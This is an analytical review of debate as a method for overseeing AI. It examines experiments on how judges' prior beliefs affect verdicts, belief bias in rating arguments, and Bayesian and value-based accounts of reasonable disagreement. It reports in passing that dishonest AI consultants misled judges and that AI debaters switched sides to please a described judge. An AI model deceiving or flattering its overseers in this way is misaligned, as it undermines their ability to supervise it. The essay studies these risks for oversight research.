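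If the pattern is real, it casts doubt on the idea that judges with accurate general beliefs make safer supervisors. A single dishonest adviser fooled people with more accurate beliefs about COVID-19 more often than people with less accurate ones.

### Reasons for caution about the COVID-19 results

Differences in practice and selection weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, so they had more practice by the time of the debates. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Either advantage could account for some of the 10-point gap in final accuracy, but the data are not enough to tell how much.

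The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on this comparison, because it was measured in the same people over the same debates. But the researchers had chosen these people for being thoughtful, and others with the same beliefs might have gained less.

It is also unclear how much the two groups disagreed on the actual claims. They started the debates with almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0%. They may have made different mistakes that balanced out, or their general views may have had little bearing on many of the claims. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and a person's opinion of vaccines is little help in guessing whether that is true. The experiment shows that debate can help people who hold strong views about a subject, but it is a weaker test of whether debate helps when those views would lead them to the wrong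 answer.

### Judges whose general belief points to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues designed their questions to create that situation. For each of ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements. They wrote the pairs so that anyone who accepted the false general statement would tend to accept the false specific one too, as with the belief that supersonic airliners never existed.

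Participants first chose between the two general statements, then gave their first answer to a specific question. The paper calls those who chose the correct general statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nothing they learned in one session could affect another. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

General beliefs affected the first answers. Across all the experiments with people, including some with panels, participants' specific answers matched their general belief about 67% of the time. Before reading a debate, 61.7% of grounded judges chose the right specific statement, compared with 20.0% of erroneous judges.

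Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests in the study). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points for those who read a debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

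That conclusion is harder to assess because the groups started 10 points apart in accuracy. The debate group had more erroneous judges, but that accounts for only about two of those points. Most of the gap arose because 20.0% of the erroneous judges in the debate group started with the right answer, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group. The researchers had treated both groups the same way up to that point, so the difference was probably due to chance.

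Low initial accuracy makes it easier to improve. On a question with two options, a group that is right 41% of the time has more wrong answers than right ones, so its accuracy will rise even if people change their answers at random. In the debate group, 23 of the 92 people changed their answer. If those 23 had been chosen at random, accuracy would have risen to about 46%.

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Random switching would rarely produce so large a difference. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 wrong answers became right and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong, about what random switching would produce. So debate seems to have moved people towards the truth, even after allowing for how many started with the wrong answer.

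The comparison with consultancy is inconclusive. A significant improvement in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. At the end, 53 of 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 consultancy judges. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Comparing how much each group changed gives a p-value of about 0.03, but that is not corrected for multiple tests, and the comparison counts the debate group's low starting accuracy in debate's favor.

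Final accuracy after debate was also modest. Judges got 53 of 92 answers right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, but these judges would still not be reliable supervisors.

### Were the true statements true?

Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources they considered reliable, wrote the false ones themselves, and did not ask experts to check either set. At least one of the general statements, that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", is open to dispute. The researchers count people who reject it as mistaken, but a well-informed person who takes "organs" to mean working hearts and kidneys could reasonably reject it.

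Errors of this kind would put some people in the wrong belief group. An error in a specific statement would be worse, because the study would record a judge who moved away from the truth as moving towards it. A few doubtful items could not explain the whole result, but they could affect its size, since there were only 23 switches.

### Questions the debate did not cover

A judge might accept the winning side's answer to one question without changing a mistaken general belief about the topic. To check this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. For example, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about a supersonic airliner's accident in 2000.

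These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second, and the second figure was not significantly better than chance. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, partly because final accuracy was almost the same as in the main experiment. But the uncertainty in that comparison is about 14 percentage points either way, so the two could differ substantially. The second questions may also have been easier than the first. Ruling that out would have required a group that answered the second question without reading a debate.

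Erroneous judges went from 31.3% to 47.9%, while grounded judges fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. This could have happened because debate corrected the general belief, since only erroneous judges had one that needed correcting. It could also have happened because the second question depended less on that belief. This part of the experiment does not show whether debate changes how people think about a topic or only how they answer one question about it.

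### Starting point or size of update?

Counting who switched helps to separate the two ways in which a belief could affect a verdict. If belief affects only the starting point, debate should correct about the same share of wrong answers in each belief group. The percentages published for the two experiments imply these counts for debate:

| Judges | Right before debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Right after debate |
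|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, grounded | 61.7% | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 70.2% |
| Carro and colleagues, erroneous | 20.0% | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 44.4% |

Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers among both erroneous and grounded judges. Erroneous judges gained 24 points and grounded judges gained 9, mainly because twice as many erroneous judges were wrong to begin with. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also corrected similar shares of wrong answers among mainstream judges and sceptics.

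A measure that includes changes in confidence gives the same result for COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues calculated how far each judge's confidence moved towards the truth, counting movement away from it as negative. With debate, the average was 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics.

These results don't rule out a moderate bias in how people respond to evidence. The margin of error on the difference in correction rates is about 15 percentage points in the COVID-19 experiment, and larger after accounting for the same people judging several debates. In the other experiment, it is about 27 points. In both studies, the group with less accurate general beliefs also gave up right answers more often, though chance could easily produce either difference.

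How strongly a judge holds a belief may matter more than which belief it is. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5% of the time if their confidence was below 40 out of 100, and 33.3% of the time if it was 70 or more. When Carro and colleagues combined all the people who had read a debate on the question they answered, less confident judges gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

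Confident judges may still give arguments as much weight as other judges do. Two judges can respond equally to a debate and still end on opposite sides, as Omar and Lena do in the bus-lane example. A record of their verdicts would show one judge persuaded and the other unmoved. To tell whether a judge is stubborn or just started further from the other side, researchers need each judge's probabilities before and after the debate, and enough judges at each starting point to compare.

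Neither experiment could assign beliefs at random. Someone who knows that controlled fusion exists probably knows other things about physics, so some of the difference between grounded and erroneous judges may come from knowledge or careful reading rather than the belief itself.

There is fairly good evidence that judges' beliefs affect which answer they favor before a debate, at least when the belief bears directly on the question. The two experiments give no clear sign that beliefs also affect how far a debate moves judges, though this is unresolved. But a different starting point can be enough to change the verdict. After reading a debate, 70% of grounded judges and 44% of erroneous judges chose the right answer. In training, debaters who argued for the truth on these questions would win most of their debates with grounded judges and lose most of them with erroneous judges.

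## Can raters separate a good argument from one they agree with?

A judge who gives the wrong verdict may still recognise which side argued better, as Lena does in the bus-lane example. If most people can do this, false beliefs would matter less, because developers could ask judges to grade the arguments as well as choose an answer. Experiments on political arguments show that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. But they also give higher grades to arguments for what they already believe, and among people with strong views, this can affect the grade more than the strength of the argument does.

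### What makes an argument good

Researchers use "argument quality" to mean several things. It can mean logical support (how much more likely the premises, if true, would make the conclusion), relevance (whether the argument bears on the question), or clarity (whether a reader can tell exactly what it claims). Some studies instead count an argument as good if people find it convincing.

Suppose people disagree about whether new street lights reduced burglary in a town. "Burglaries fell by a fifth after the lights went up, and stayed level in a similar town without them" gives real support to the claim that they did. "The lights cost less than planned" is clear but irrelevant. "Anyone who has walked home in the dark knows they work" offers almost no support, yet it might convince more people than the burglary figures.

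Persuasiveness can't be the standard for testing judges, because if a good argument is whatever convinces people, no judge could ever be convinced by a bad one. For example, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible statements were. AI-written reasons for a statement raised its average rating, and reasons against it lowered the rating. These changes show that the reasons influenced people, but not whether the reasons were good.

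Researchers can assess support, relevance and clarity before any judge sees the argument. Clarity is the least useful on its own, since a bad argument can be very clear. Support is easy to establish in syllogisms, where the conclusion either follows from the premises or does not. Everyday arguments almost never prove their conclusions, so someone has to decide how much support is enough. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West relied on their own intuitions, then checked them against the ratings of eight philosophy experts.

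### Rating arguments about abortion and gun control

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) deliberately built weak arguments. Participants first rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument about each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

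The good arguments summarised evidence from a website that sets out both sides of political disputes. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Hedrih's (2025) news account of the paper, 49 people first compared the good and bad versions side by side to check that the difference was noticeable. Most of the 49 were Democrats, so the check was not very independent.

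Participants gave good arguments higher ratings than bad ones, but in the first experiment belief affected ratings about three times as much as quality did. Stating a belief first might have encouraged people to rate arguments by it, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before saying what they believed. The order made no apparent difference.

Deans-Browne and colleagues give more detailed figures from a replication with 152 people in the United States. Every argument was 75 words long. Some weak arguments were appeals to authority that relied on a public figure's endorsement, and others were inconsistent, with one piece of evidence against the conclusion between two for it. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Each extra point of agreement with an argument's conclusion raised its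 rating by about 0.325 points, or 1.95 points across the whole belief scale.

The finding that belief outweighs quality depends on which differences the researchers compare. In this replication, the effect of belief was 1.3 times the effect of quality when the weak argument was an appeal to authority, and 2.5 times when it was an inconsistent argument. Worse arguments would have made quality look more important. The belief figure also compares people at opposite ends of the belief scale. Two people one point either side of the middle would differ by only 0.65 points in their ratings, less than the gap between a good argument and an inconsistent one.

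Belief raised the ratings of good and weak arguments by about the same amount. People with strong views therefore still noticed weak arguments on their own side, although they rated them more generously than their opponents did. The earlier *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) even suggested that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

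People may rate arguments they agree with more highly because those arguments remind them of other things they know, which they then mistake for part of the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. They had 112 people rate arguments, then gave them a surprise test of which statements they had seen. If the explanation were right, people would have been more likely to "remember" statements that fitted their beliefs, whether or not those statements had appeared. This happened only slightly for inconsistent arguments and not at all for good ones. Belief still shifted ratings by 1.2 points across the scale, while the difference between good and inconsistent arguments was 0.68 points.

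These experiments come from one group of researchers, but Stanovich and West had also found that beliefs predicted people's ratings better than argument quality did. Some people may be better than others at separating the two. *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength* (Montez and Harwood, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which those more aware that their own beliefs could be wrong were better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones.

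### Low ratings from people who were still persuaded

Some of the same researchers studied arguments about immigration in Britain in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 840 adults in total, people rated identical arguments differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants. Those who viewed immigrants favourably gave higher ratings to arguments in immigrants' favour, and those who did not gave higher ratings to arguments against them.

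A smaller study, *Reducing Negative Attitudes Towards Immigrants* (Yousefi, Echterbeck and colleagues, 2025), also measured whether the arguments changed people's minds. The researchers randomly assigned 349 people born in the UK to read two arguments of about 200 words each, either both in favour of immigrants or both against them. Participants answered six questions about their attitudes beforehand and six different ones afterwards. Each point of difference in attitude on a five-point scale changed the rating of an argument by about half a point.

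Even so, average attitudes moved towards the side people had read, by 0.19 points after the arguments against immigrants and 0.13 points after the arguments in their favour. People who began with the most positive attitudes gave the arguments against immigrants their lowest ratings. Yet those arguments still persuaded them. They became 0.48 points more negative after reading them, compared with 0.04 points for similar people who read the pair in immigrants' favour.

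The results for people who began with the most negative attitudes are harder to interpret, partly because there were few of them. These participants became 0.41 points less negative after reading arguments in immigrants' favour, but also 0.26 points less negative after reading arguments against immigrants. The hostile arguments probably didn't make them friendlier. A likelier explanation is that people with extreme scores on one set of questions tend to have milder scores on another.

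### When the premises are in dispute

Rating an argument more highly because one believes its conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose an argument for gun control says that states with stricter laws have fewer shootings. This premise might have an 80% chance of being true if such laws work and a 20% chance if they don't. Before checking it, a rater who is 90% sure that the laws work should think the premise 74% likely, and a rater who is only 10% sure should think it 26% likely. The two can agree on how much the premise would prove if true, but the second has more reason to expect it to be false.

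A reader may also doubt the source. Yousefi and colleagues (2025) point out that it can be reasonable to conclude that someone who reports something seemingly very improbable is unreliable. They described their sources as trustworthy, which should have reduced this problem, but readers could still doubt them. Participants in the memory experiment were instructed to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Whether the evidence is true is a separate question, but a reader who thinks a premise is false may find it hard to judge the support without also judging the truth.

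The third experiment in Deans-Browne and Singmann's paper seems to avoid the difficulty. For each topic, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions used almost the same sentences in a different order. Hedrih reports that participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own political leaning. The difference must therefore have come from their beliefs, but those could include beliefs about the premises. Someone who accepts the sentences in favour of legal abortion and rejects those against it will see a mostly sound case for legal abortion and a poor case against it, even though the two arguments use almost the same sentences.

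A more decisive experiment would use a subject on which nobody has an opinion, such as whether an invented fertiliser increases crop yields. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to see early evidence that it works and the other half to see early evidence that it doesn't. Everyone would then read the same results from a separate trial, treat them as accurate, and rate only how strongly they supported the claim that the fertiliser works. If the groups still gave different ratings, disputed premises could not be the reason. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step is to change people's beliefs directly and see whether their ratings change.

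Even if the groups gave the same ratings, however, political beliefs might still distort judgement, because people hold them for longer and care about them more. An experiment on real political questions could ask raters separately how likely each premise is and how much it would prove if true. If people reason as the gun-control example suggests, their belief in the conclusion should affect only their answer about likelihood.

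### AI debaters arguing against their own beliefs

A debater's beliefs might also affect how good its arguments are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which preceded their experiment on people with false general beliefs. Four AI models debated subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The only judge was also an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

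The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 of 300. This shows that the remaining answers were stable, though the researchers concede that it is a fairly weak test of belief.

Before some of the debates and consultancies, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty before revenge might read that the judge was vindictive. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description. The description was fictional, however, and the real judge had instructions to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that these models will choose a side to please a judge, but not whether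 doing so wins debates.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would explain in every pairing of models except one. Carro and colleagues call this a bias in the judge, but the second speaker could read and answer the opponent's latest argument, so it may sometimes have won because it had the better case. The researchers also ran simultaneous debates and showed the judge each of those transcripts in both orders.

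All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge's own opinions could produce the same result. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side, and chose the same answer in about 20 of them on average. If the judge and debaters tended to share moral views, a model defending its own belief would usually be defending the judge's belief too. Making each model argue both sides is fair to the models, but it doesn't remove this problem. A better comparison would use only questions on which the two debaters disagreed and the judge had no clear preference.

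Another AI model, GPT-5-chat, then compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on opposite sides of a question, without being told which side the debater believed. It usually rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence, even though such arguments were worse at winning debates.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, but they doubt that this explanation, which comes from research on people, applies to AI systems. Alternatively, the less popular side of a moral question may need more explanation. A debater who defends accepting a bribe has more to explain than one who says bribery is wrong, and may write a fuller argument and still lose.

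The two measures also came from different judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who won, and GPT-5-chat marked individual arguments outside the debate, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models. None of the marks directly measured how well an argument supported its conclusion. An argument could score well for evidence by including many facts and examples, even if they did little to support that conclusion.

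### From a rating to a verdict

Rating an argument is some way from judging a two-sided debate. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' replication, each participant saw only one argument on each claim, and no opponent pointed out its flaws. Stanovich and West did present their arguments as part of a dialogue, but each was a single sentence, and participants rated its strength instead of choosing a winner. The average ratings from the replication still allow a rough prediction of what would happen if a judge saw a good argument against their own view and a weak argument for it:

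| Strength of the judge's belief, in points from the middle of the scale | Advantage for the argument the judge agrees with | Lead of a good opposing argument over an appeal to authority | Lead of a good opposing argument over an inconsistent argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.15 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 1.95 | −0.50 | −1.16 |

A negative number means the judge would rate the weak argument higher. On this estimate, only people with the strongest beliefs would prefer an appeal to authority to a good argument against their view. Both they and people with moderately strong beliefs would prefer an inconsistent argument to the good one.

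A real debate could turn out differently. An opponent could point out that a celebrity's endorsement proves nothing, or that half the evidence contradicts the conclusion. Seeing the arguments together might also make the difference in quality more obvious. But a skilled debater could make the weakness harder to spot than it was in these short texts.

Predicting a judge's ratings accurately isn't enough to predict the verdict, because a judge can rate the opposing argument lower and still move towards its conclusion, as some readers did in the immigration study. The political claims also have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether people who are better at rating arguments would be more likely to reach the truth.

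Replacing verdicts with grades would therefore not remove the influence of belief, and could make it worse in training. The judge in the middle row would correctly rate a good argument above an appeal to authority, but by 0.15 points instead of 1.45. If the reward depended only on which side won, this judge would give the same reward as an unbiased one, but if it depended on the grades, debaters would lose nearly all the benefit of arguing well.

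## When is it reasonable for two judges to disagree about the same argument?

Two judges can read the same transcript carefully and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. They may have started with different beliefs or may care about different things. Writers on rhetoric, logic and probability have all tried to explain how an argument's strength can depend on its audience without concluding that any argument is good if it persuades someone.

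### Persuading one person and convincing everyone

In *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treat argument as a way of winning an audience's agreement. They infer that it is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". In their view, a speaker who wants to succeed must know which premises the audience already accepts.

For Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, a trick that works on a judge is not necessarily a good argument, because they distinguish persuading from convincing. A persuasive argument is meant to be valid only for a particular audience, while a convincing one is meant to win over every rational being. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) connects this to their distinction between particular audiences and a "universal audience" of all reasonable people. If a debater defending a bus lane tells a judge who cycles to work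 that cyclists like it, the debater is trying to persuade that judge. If the debater instead compares journey times with those on a similar road, the debater is trying to convince anyone.

The usual objection to the universal audience is that the speaker constructs it. According to McMaster University's seminar notes on the book, the speaker imagines this audience's agreement and claims a right to it. If a few real people disagree, the speaker can dismiss them as unreasonable, and if many do, the speaker can appeal to an elite instead. Two debaters could each claim the universal audience's support for opposite answers, and a judge could not settle which of them was entitled to it. One comment in the notes adds that a speaker can be wrong about what is reasonable, so even an imagined universal audience may accept a bad argument.

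Experimenters can run into a similar problem if they choose judges partly for agreeing with one another, as Khan and colleagues did. The questions in that study had known answers, so the researchers could still measure the remaining judges' accuracy. On a question with no known answer, dropping the judges who disagree would produce a consensus with nothing to check it against.

### Arguments that every audience accepts

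Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, takes from Perelman the idea that people disagree because they rank values differently, and makes it precise enough to compute with. He starts with a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, then assigns each argument the value that accepting it would promote or protect. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) follows the later literature in calling a ranking of these values an "audience".

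For a given audience, argument $x$ defeats argument $y$ under this condition:

$$\text{defeats}(x,y)\iff \text{attacks}(x,y)\ \text{ and not }\ \text{val}(y)\succ\text{val}(x),$$

where $\succ$ means "ranks above". An attack therefore fails if the audience cares more about the value behind the argument under attack. Bench-Capon's simplest case is a dispute over income tax. One person wants to raise it for the sake of equality, and the other opposes this because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can grant that the other has a point, and each still keeps their own conclusion.

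An audience should accept every argument that nothing defeats, reject the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeat the process with the rest. This gives a single answer for any full ranking of the values, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

Bench-Capon's longer example concerns Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers to save his life. The question is whether he must compensate her. The table gives the arguments in two stages, first A to D alone and then all six:

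| Argument | Value | Attackers | Who accepts it, with A to D only | Who accepts it, with all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. People may use others' property to save their own lives | Life | B, E | Those who put life first | Nobody |
| B. Anyone who takes property must compensate the owner | Property | C | Those who put property first | Everyone |
| C. Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | D, F | Those who put life first | Nobody |
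| D. Even starvation is no defence to theft | Property | A | Those who put property first | Everyone |
| E. Hal endangers Carla by using her insulin | Life | B | – | Those who put life first |
| F. Nobody should save their own life by endangering another's | Life | A | – | Everyone |

With only the first four arguments, the two audiences accept none of the same ones. People who put life first accept A because B's attack on it fails. A then defeats D, so C survives and defeats B. They conclude that Hal owes nothing if he cannot pay. People who put property first accept B and D for the corresponding reasons, so they conclude that Hal does wrong if he cannot pay.

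Adding E and F changes this. People who put life first accept E because its only attacker, B, rests on a value they rank lower. E defeats A, so F survives and defeats C. C was the only argument against B, so these people must now accept B. People who put property first accept B immediately because C's attack on it fails. Everyone now agrees that Hal has to compensate Carla, though their reasoning differs.

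Bench-Capon calls B, D and F "objectively acceptable", meaning that every audience should accept them. An argument has this status if every attack on it fails, however the audience ranks the values. An attack can fail because the audience ranks the attacker's value lower or because another argument has defeated the attacker. The first can't happen when the attack and its target appeal to the same value. In Hal's case, an appeal to Carla's life changed the minds of people who would have dismissed an appeal to her property. A debater who doesn't know the judge's priorities would presumably do well to answer an argument by appealing to the same value.

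Facts also affect whether values decide the outcome. If Carla were a pharmacist who did not need insulin, E would be false, and the two audiences would disagree about compensation again. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values, so they can defeat any argument they attack.

An argument is "objectively acceptable" only relative to the arguments raised so far, and Bench-Capon gives rules for choosing a new argument that will change another's status. Agreement also tends to be harder to reach with more values, since three values allow six full rankings. In an example from *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011), every argument is acceptable under at least one of the six rankings, but only two are acceptable under all of them.

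The method also assumes that everyone agrees which arguments attack which. Judges in a debate may well disagree about that, for instance if one misses a refutation or doubts a factual claim. Explaining such disagreements requires an account of the judges' beliefs as well as their values.

### Weighing an argument equally and reaching opposite verdicts

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use probability to provide one. They treat a person's confidence in a claim as a probability, and an argument as evidence that should change it. If $H$ is the claim and $D$ the evidence, Bayes' rule in its odds form is

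$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds on the claim beforehand. The one before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

Suppose an argument has a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who starts at a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. A judge who starts at 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or about 0.31. Both judges have given the argument the same weight, but one now thinks the claim is probably true and the other thinks it is probably false. Any judge who starts below 0.2 will also conclude that the claim is probably false.

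More evidence should eventually bring the two judges together. A second argument of the same strength, using independent evidence, would take the doubtful judge from 0.31 to 0.64. Someone who started at 0.01 would need four such arguments to get that far. Hahn and Oaksford note that no amount of evidence can move a person who starts at exactly 0 or 1, and that everyday arguments often supply too little evidence to make starting beliefs irrelevant. They think a theory of argument should allow for the reasonable disagreement that remains.

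They also separate how convinced a person ends up from how much the argument changed that person's mind. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, and a believer will be fully convinced of its conclusion after hearing it. But it gives no one a reason to change their mind, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is as poor as an argument can be.

### What different verdicts show about bias

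According to Hahn and Oaksford, people who differ only in their prior beliefs should still agree about which arguments are stronger. If they don't, their disagreement is rational only if something else also differs between them. Opposite verdicts alone are therefore not evidence of bias, since the judges may have started with different beliefs. But if two judges give different weight to the same evidence, that difference needs explaining. We can estimate the weight by dividing each judge's odds after the debate by their odds before it.

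In the bus-lane example, this gives about 4.5 for both Omar and Lena, who reached opposite verdicts, but only 2.1 for Ruth, who agreed with Omar. So by this test Ruth is the judge whose response needs an explanation, even though her verdict was correct. She might have already known that buses on the parallel road had sped up, in which case she learned less from the debate than the others did. Or her figures may be imprecise. If she had answered 98% at the end instead of 95%, her ratio would have been 5.4. Hahn and Oaksford defend the use of rough probabilities, which are good enough for many purposes, but this estimate becomes unreliable when a judge is nearly certain.

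Judges can also have good reasons to disagree about how strong the evidence is. One of Hahn and Oaksford's examples is the argument that a drug must be safe because a test found no toxic effects. Suppose the test finds no toxic effects in 90% of safe drugs. A judge who thinks it also detects 95% of toxic drugs should give that result a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. A judge who thinks it detects only 30% of them should use 0.90/0.70, or about 1.3. If both started out 50% confident that the drug was safe, the first would end at 95% and the second at 56%. Neither needs to be biased, and they could settle the disagreement by finding out how good the test is. The same kind of argument is hopeless for "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", since nobody has a test that would reliably detect their absence.

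### When the same evidence moves people apart

Reasonable people with different background beliefs can even change their minds in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. The spectator who thinks Smith is playing white becomes more confident that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black becomes less confident.

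Jern and colleagues work out when the same evidence can reasonably move two people's beliefs about a claim further apart. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white in a chess game, their beliefs may move apart.

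They apply this to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies. One study suggested that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Supporters became more confident that it does, and opponents became less confident. Jern and colleagues describe beliefs that would justify these opposite changes, which many psychologists have taken as plain irrationality.

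Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts think otherwise. If the experts are right, any given study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct conclusion. If they are wrong, their bias reduces this to 50%. Two studies will contradict each other 18% of the time when the experts are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong. A contradiction therefore suggests that the experts are wrong, which to this supporter means the death penalty probably deters crime. By Bayes' rule, seeing the contradiction raises the supporter's confidence in deterrence from 80% to about 88%. For an opponent with the opposite beliefs, it lowers that confidence from 20% to about 12%.

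This shows only that the participants in the 1979 experiment could have been reasonable, and Jern and colleagues claim no more than that. Nobody knows what the participants assumed about experts.

Jern and colleagues had more control over background beliefs in their own experiment, where 417 people diagnosed a patient with one of four invented diseases. Participants learned how common each disease was and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more confident in their first diagnosis. Among those who also had to choose which test was right, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group.

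*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues) repeated this with 314 people and found a similar pattern, 45% against 31%. But the average change in confidence was about the same as in the control group, whereas an ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65% to 83%. In a second study with 1,206 people, telling participants that one diagnosis would raise their taxes had no clear effect on how they responded to the evidence. On these invented problems, people seem to polarise less than they reasonably could.

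Real political arguments don't always polarize people either. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017), 124 students read arguments about issues such as animal testing. They gave higher ratings to arguments they already agreed with, but on average their views shifted towards whichever side they had read, and hardly changed after they read both.

A judge who moves the "wrong" way may have a good reason, but some responses are unreasonable whatever the judge's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. Under the usual rules of probability, a person's confidence now must equal the average confidence they expect to have later. If a judge is 60% confident and sees an even chance that the debate will raise this to 80%, they must expect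 it to fall to 40% otherwise. A judge who expects to become more confident whatever the debaters say should already be more confident.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that this rule applies regardless of background beliefs. Jern and colleagues' account therefore can't justify polarisation that people can predict in themselves. Dorst thinks such polarisation can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous (when the right response to it isn't obvious), but he has to give up some standard assumptions to show this.

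The rule is about what the judge can predict. An experimenter who has already read the transcript may know which way it will push people, and that is not irrational. In practice, a judge's reason for discounting evidence is good only if it could also count against the judge's own side. A judge who dismisses a study because of who ran it should be just as wary when the same researchers report a result the judge likes.

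### Questions of fact and questions of value

On a factual question, a verdict can be reasonable and still wrong. If the claim with the likelihood ratio of 4 is true, the judge who started at 0.1 gives the wrong answer despite weighing the argument perfectly. Bayes' rule doesn't determine starting beliefs, so a judge who begins with an absurd one can also pass the test. A developer who needs correct verdicts may therefore have to find better-informed judges or supply more evidence, even when the judges are unbiased.

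Questions of value may have no correct verdict. Two judges could agree about exactly how a tax rise would affect equality and enterprise, accept that both matter, and still disagree about whether to raise the tax. More evidence about the effects would not resolve their disagreement. Bench-Capon's method can show which conclusions follow from each ranking of values, but not whether one ranking is better than another.

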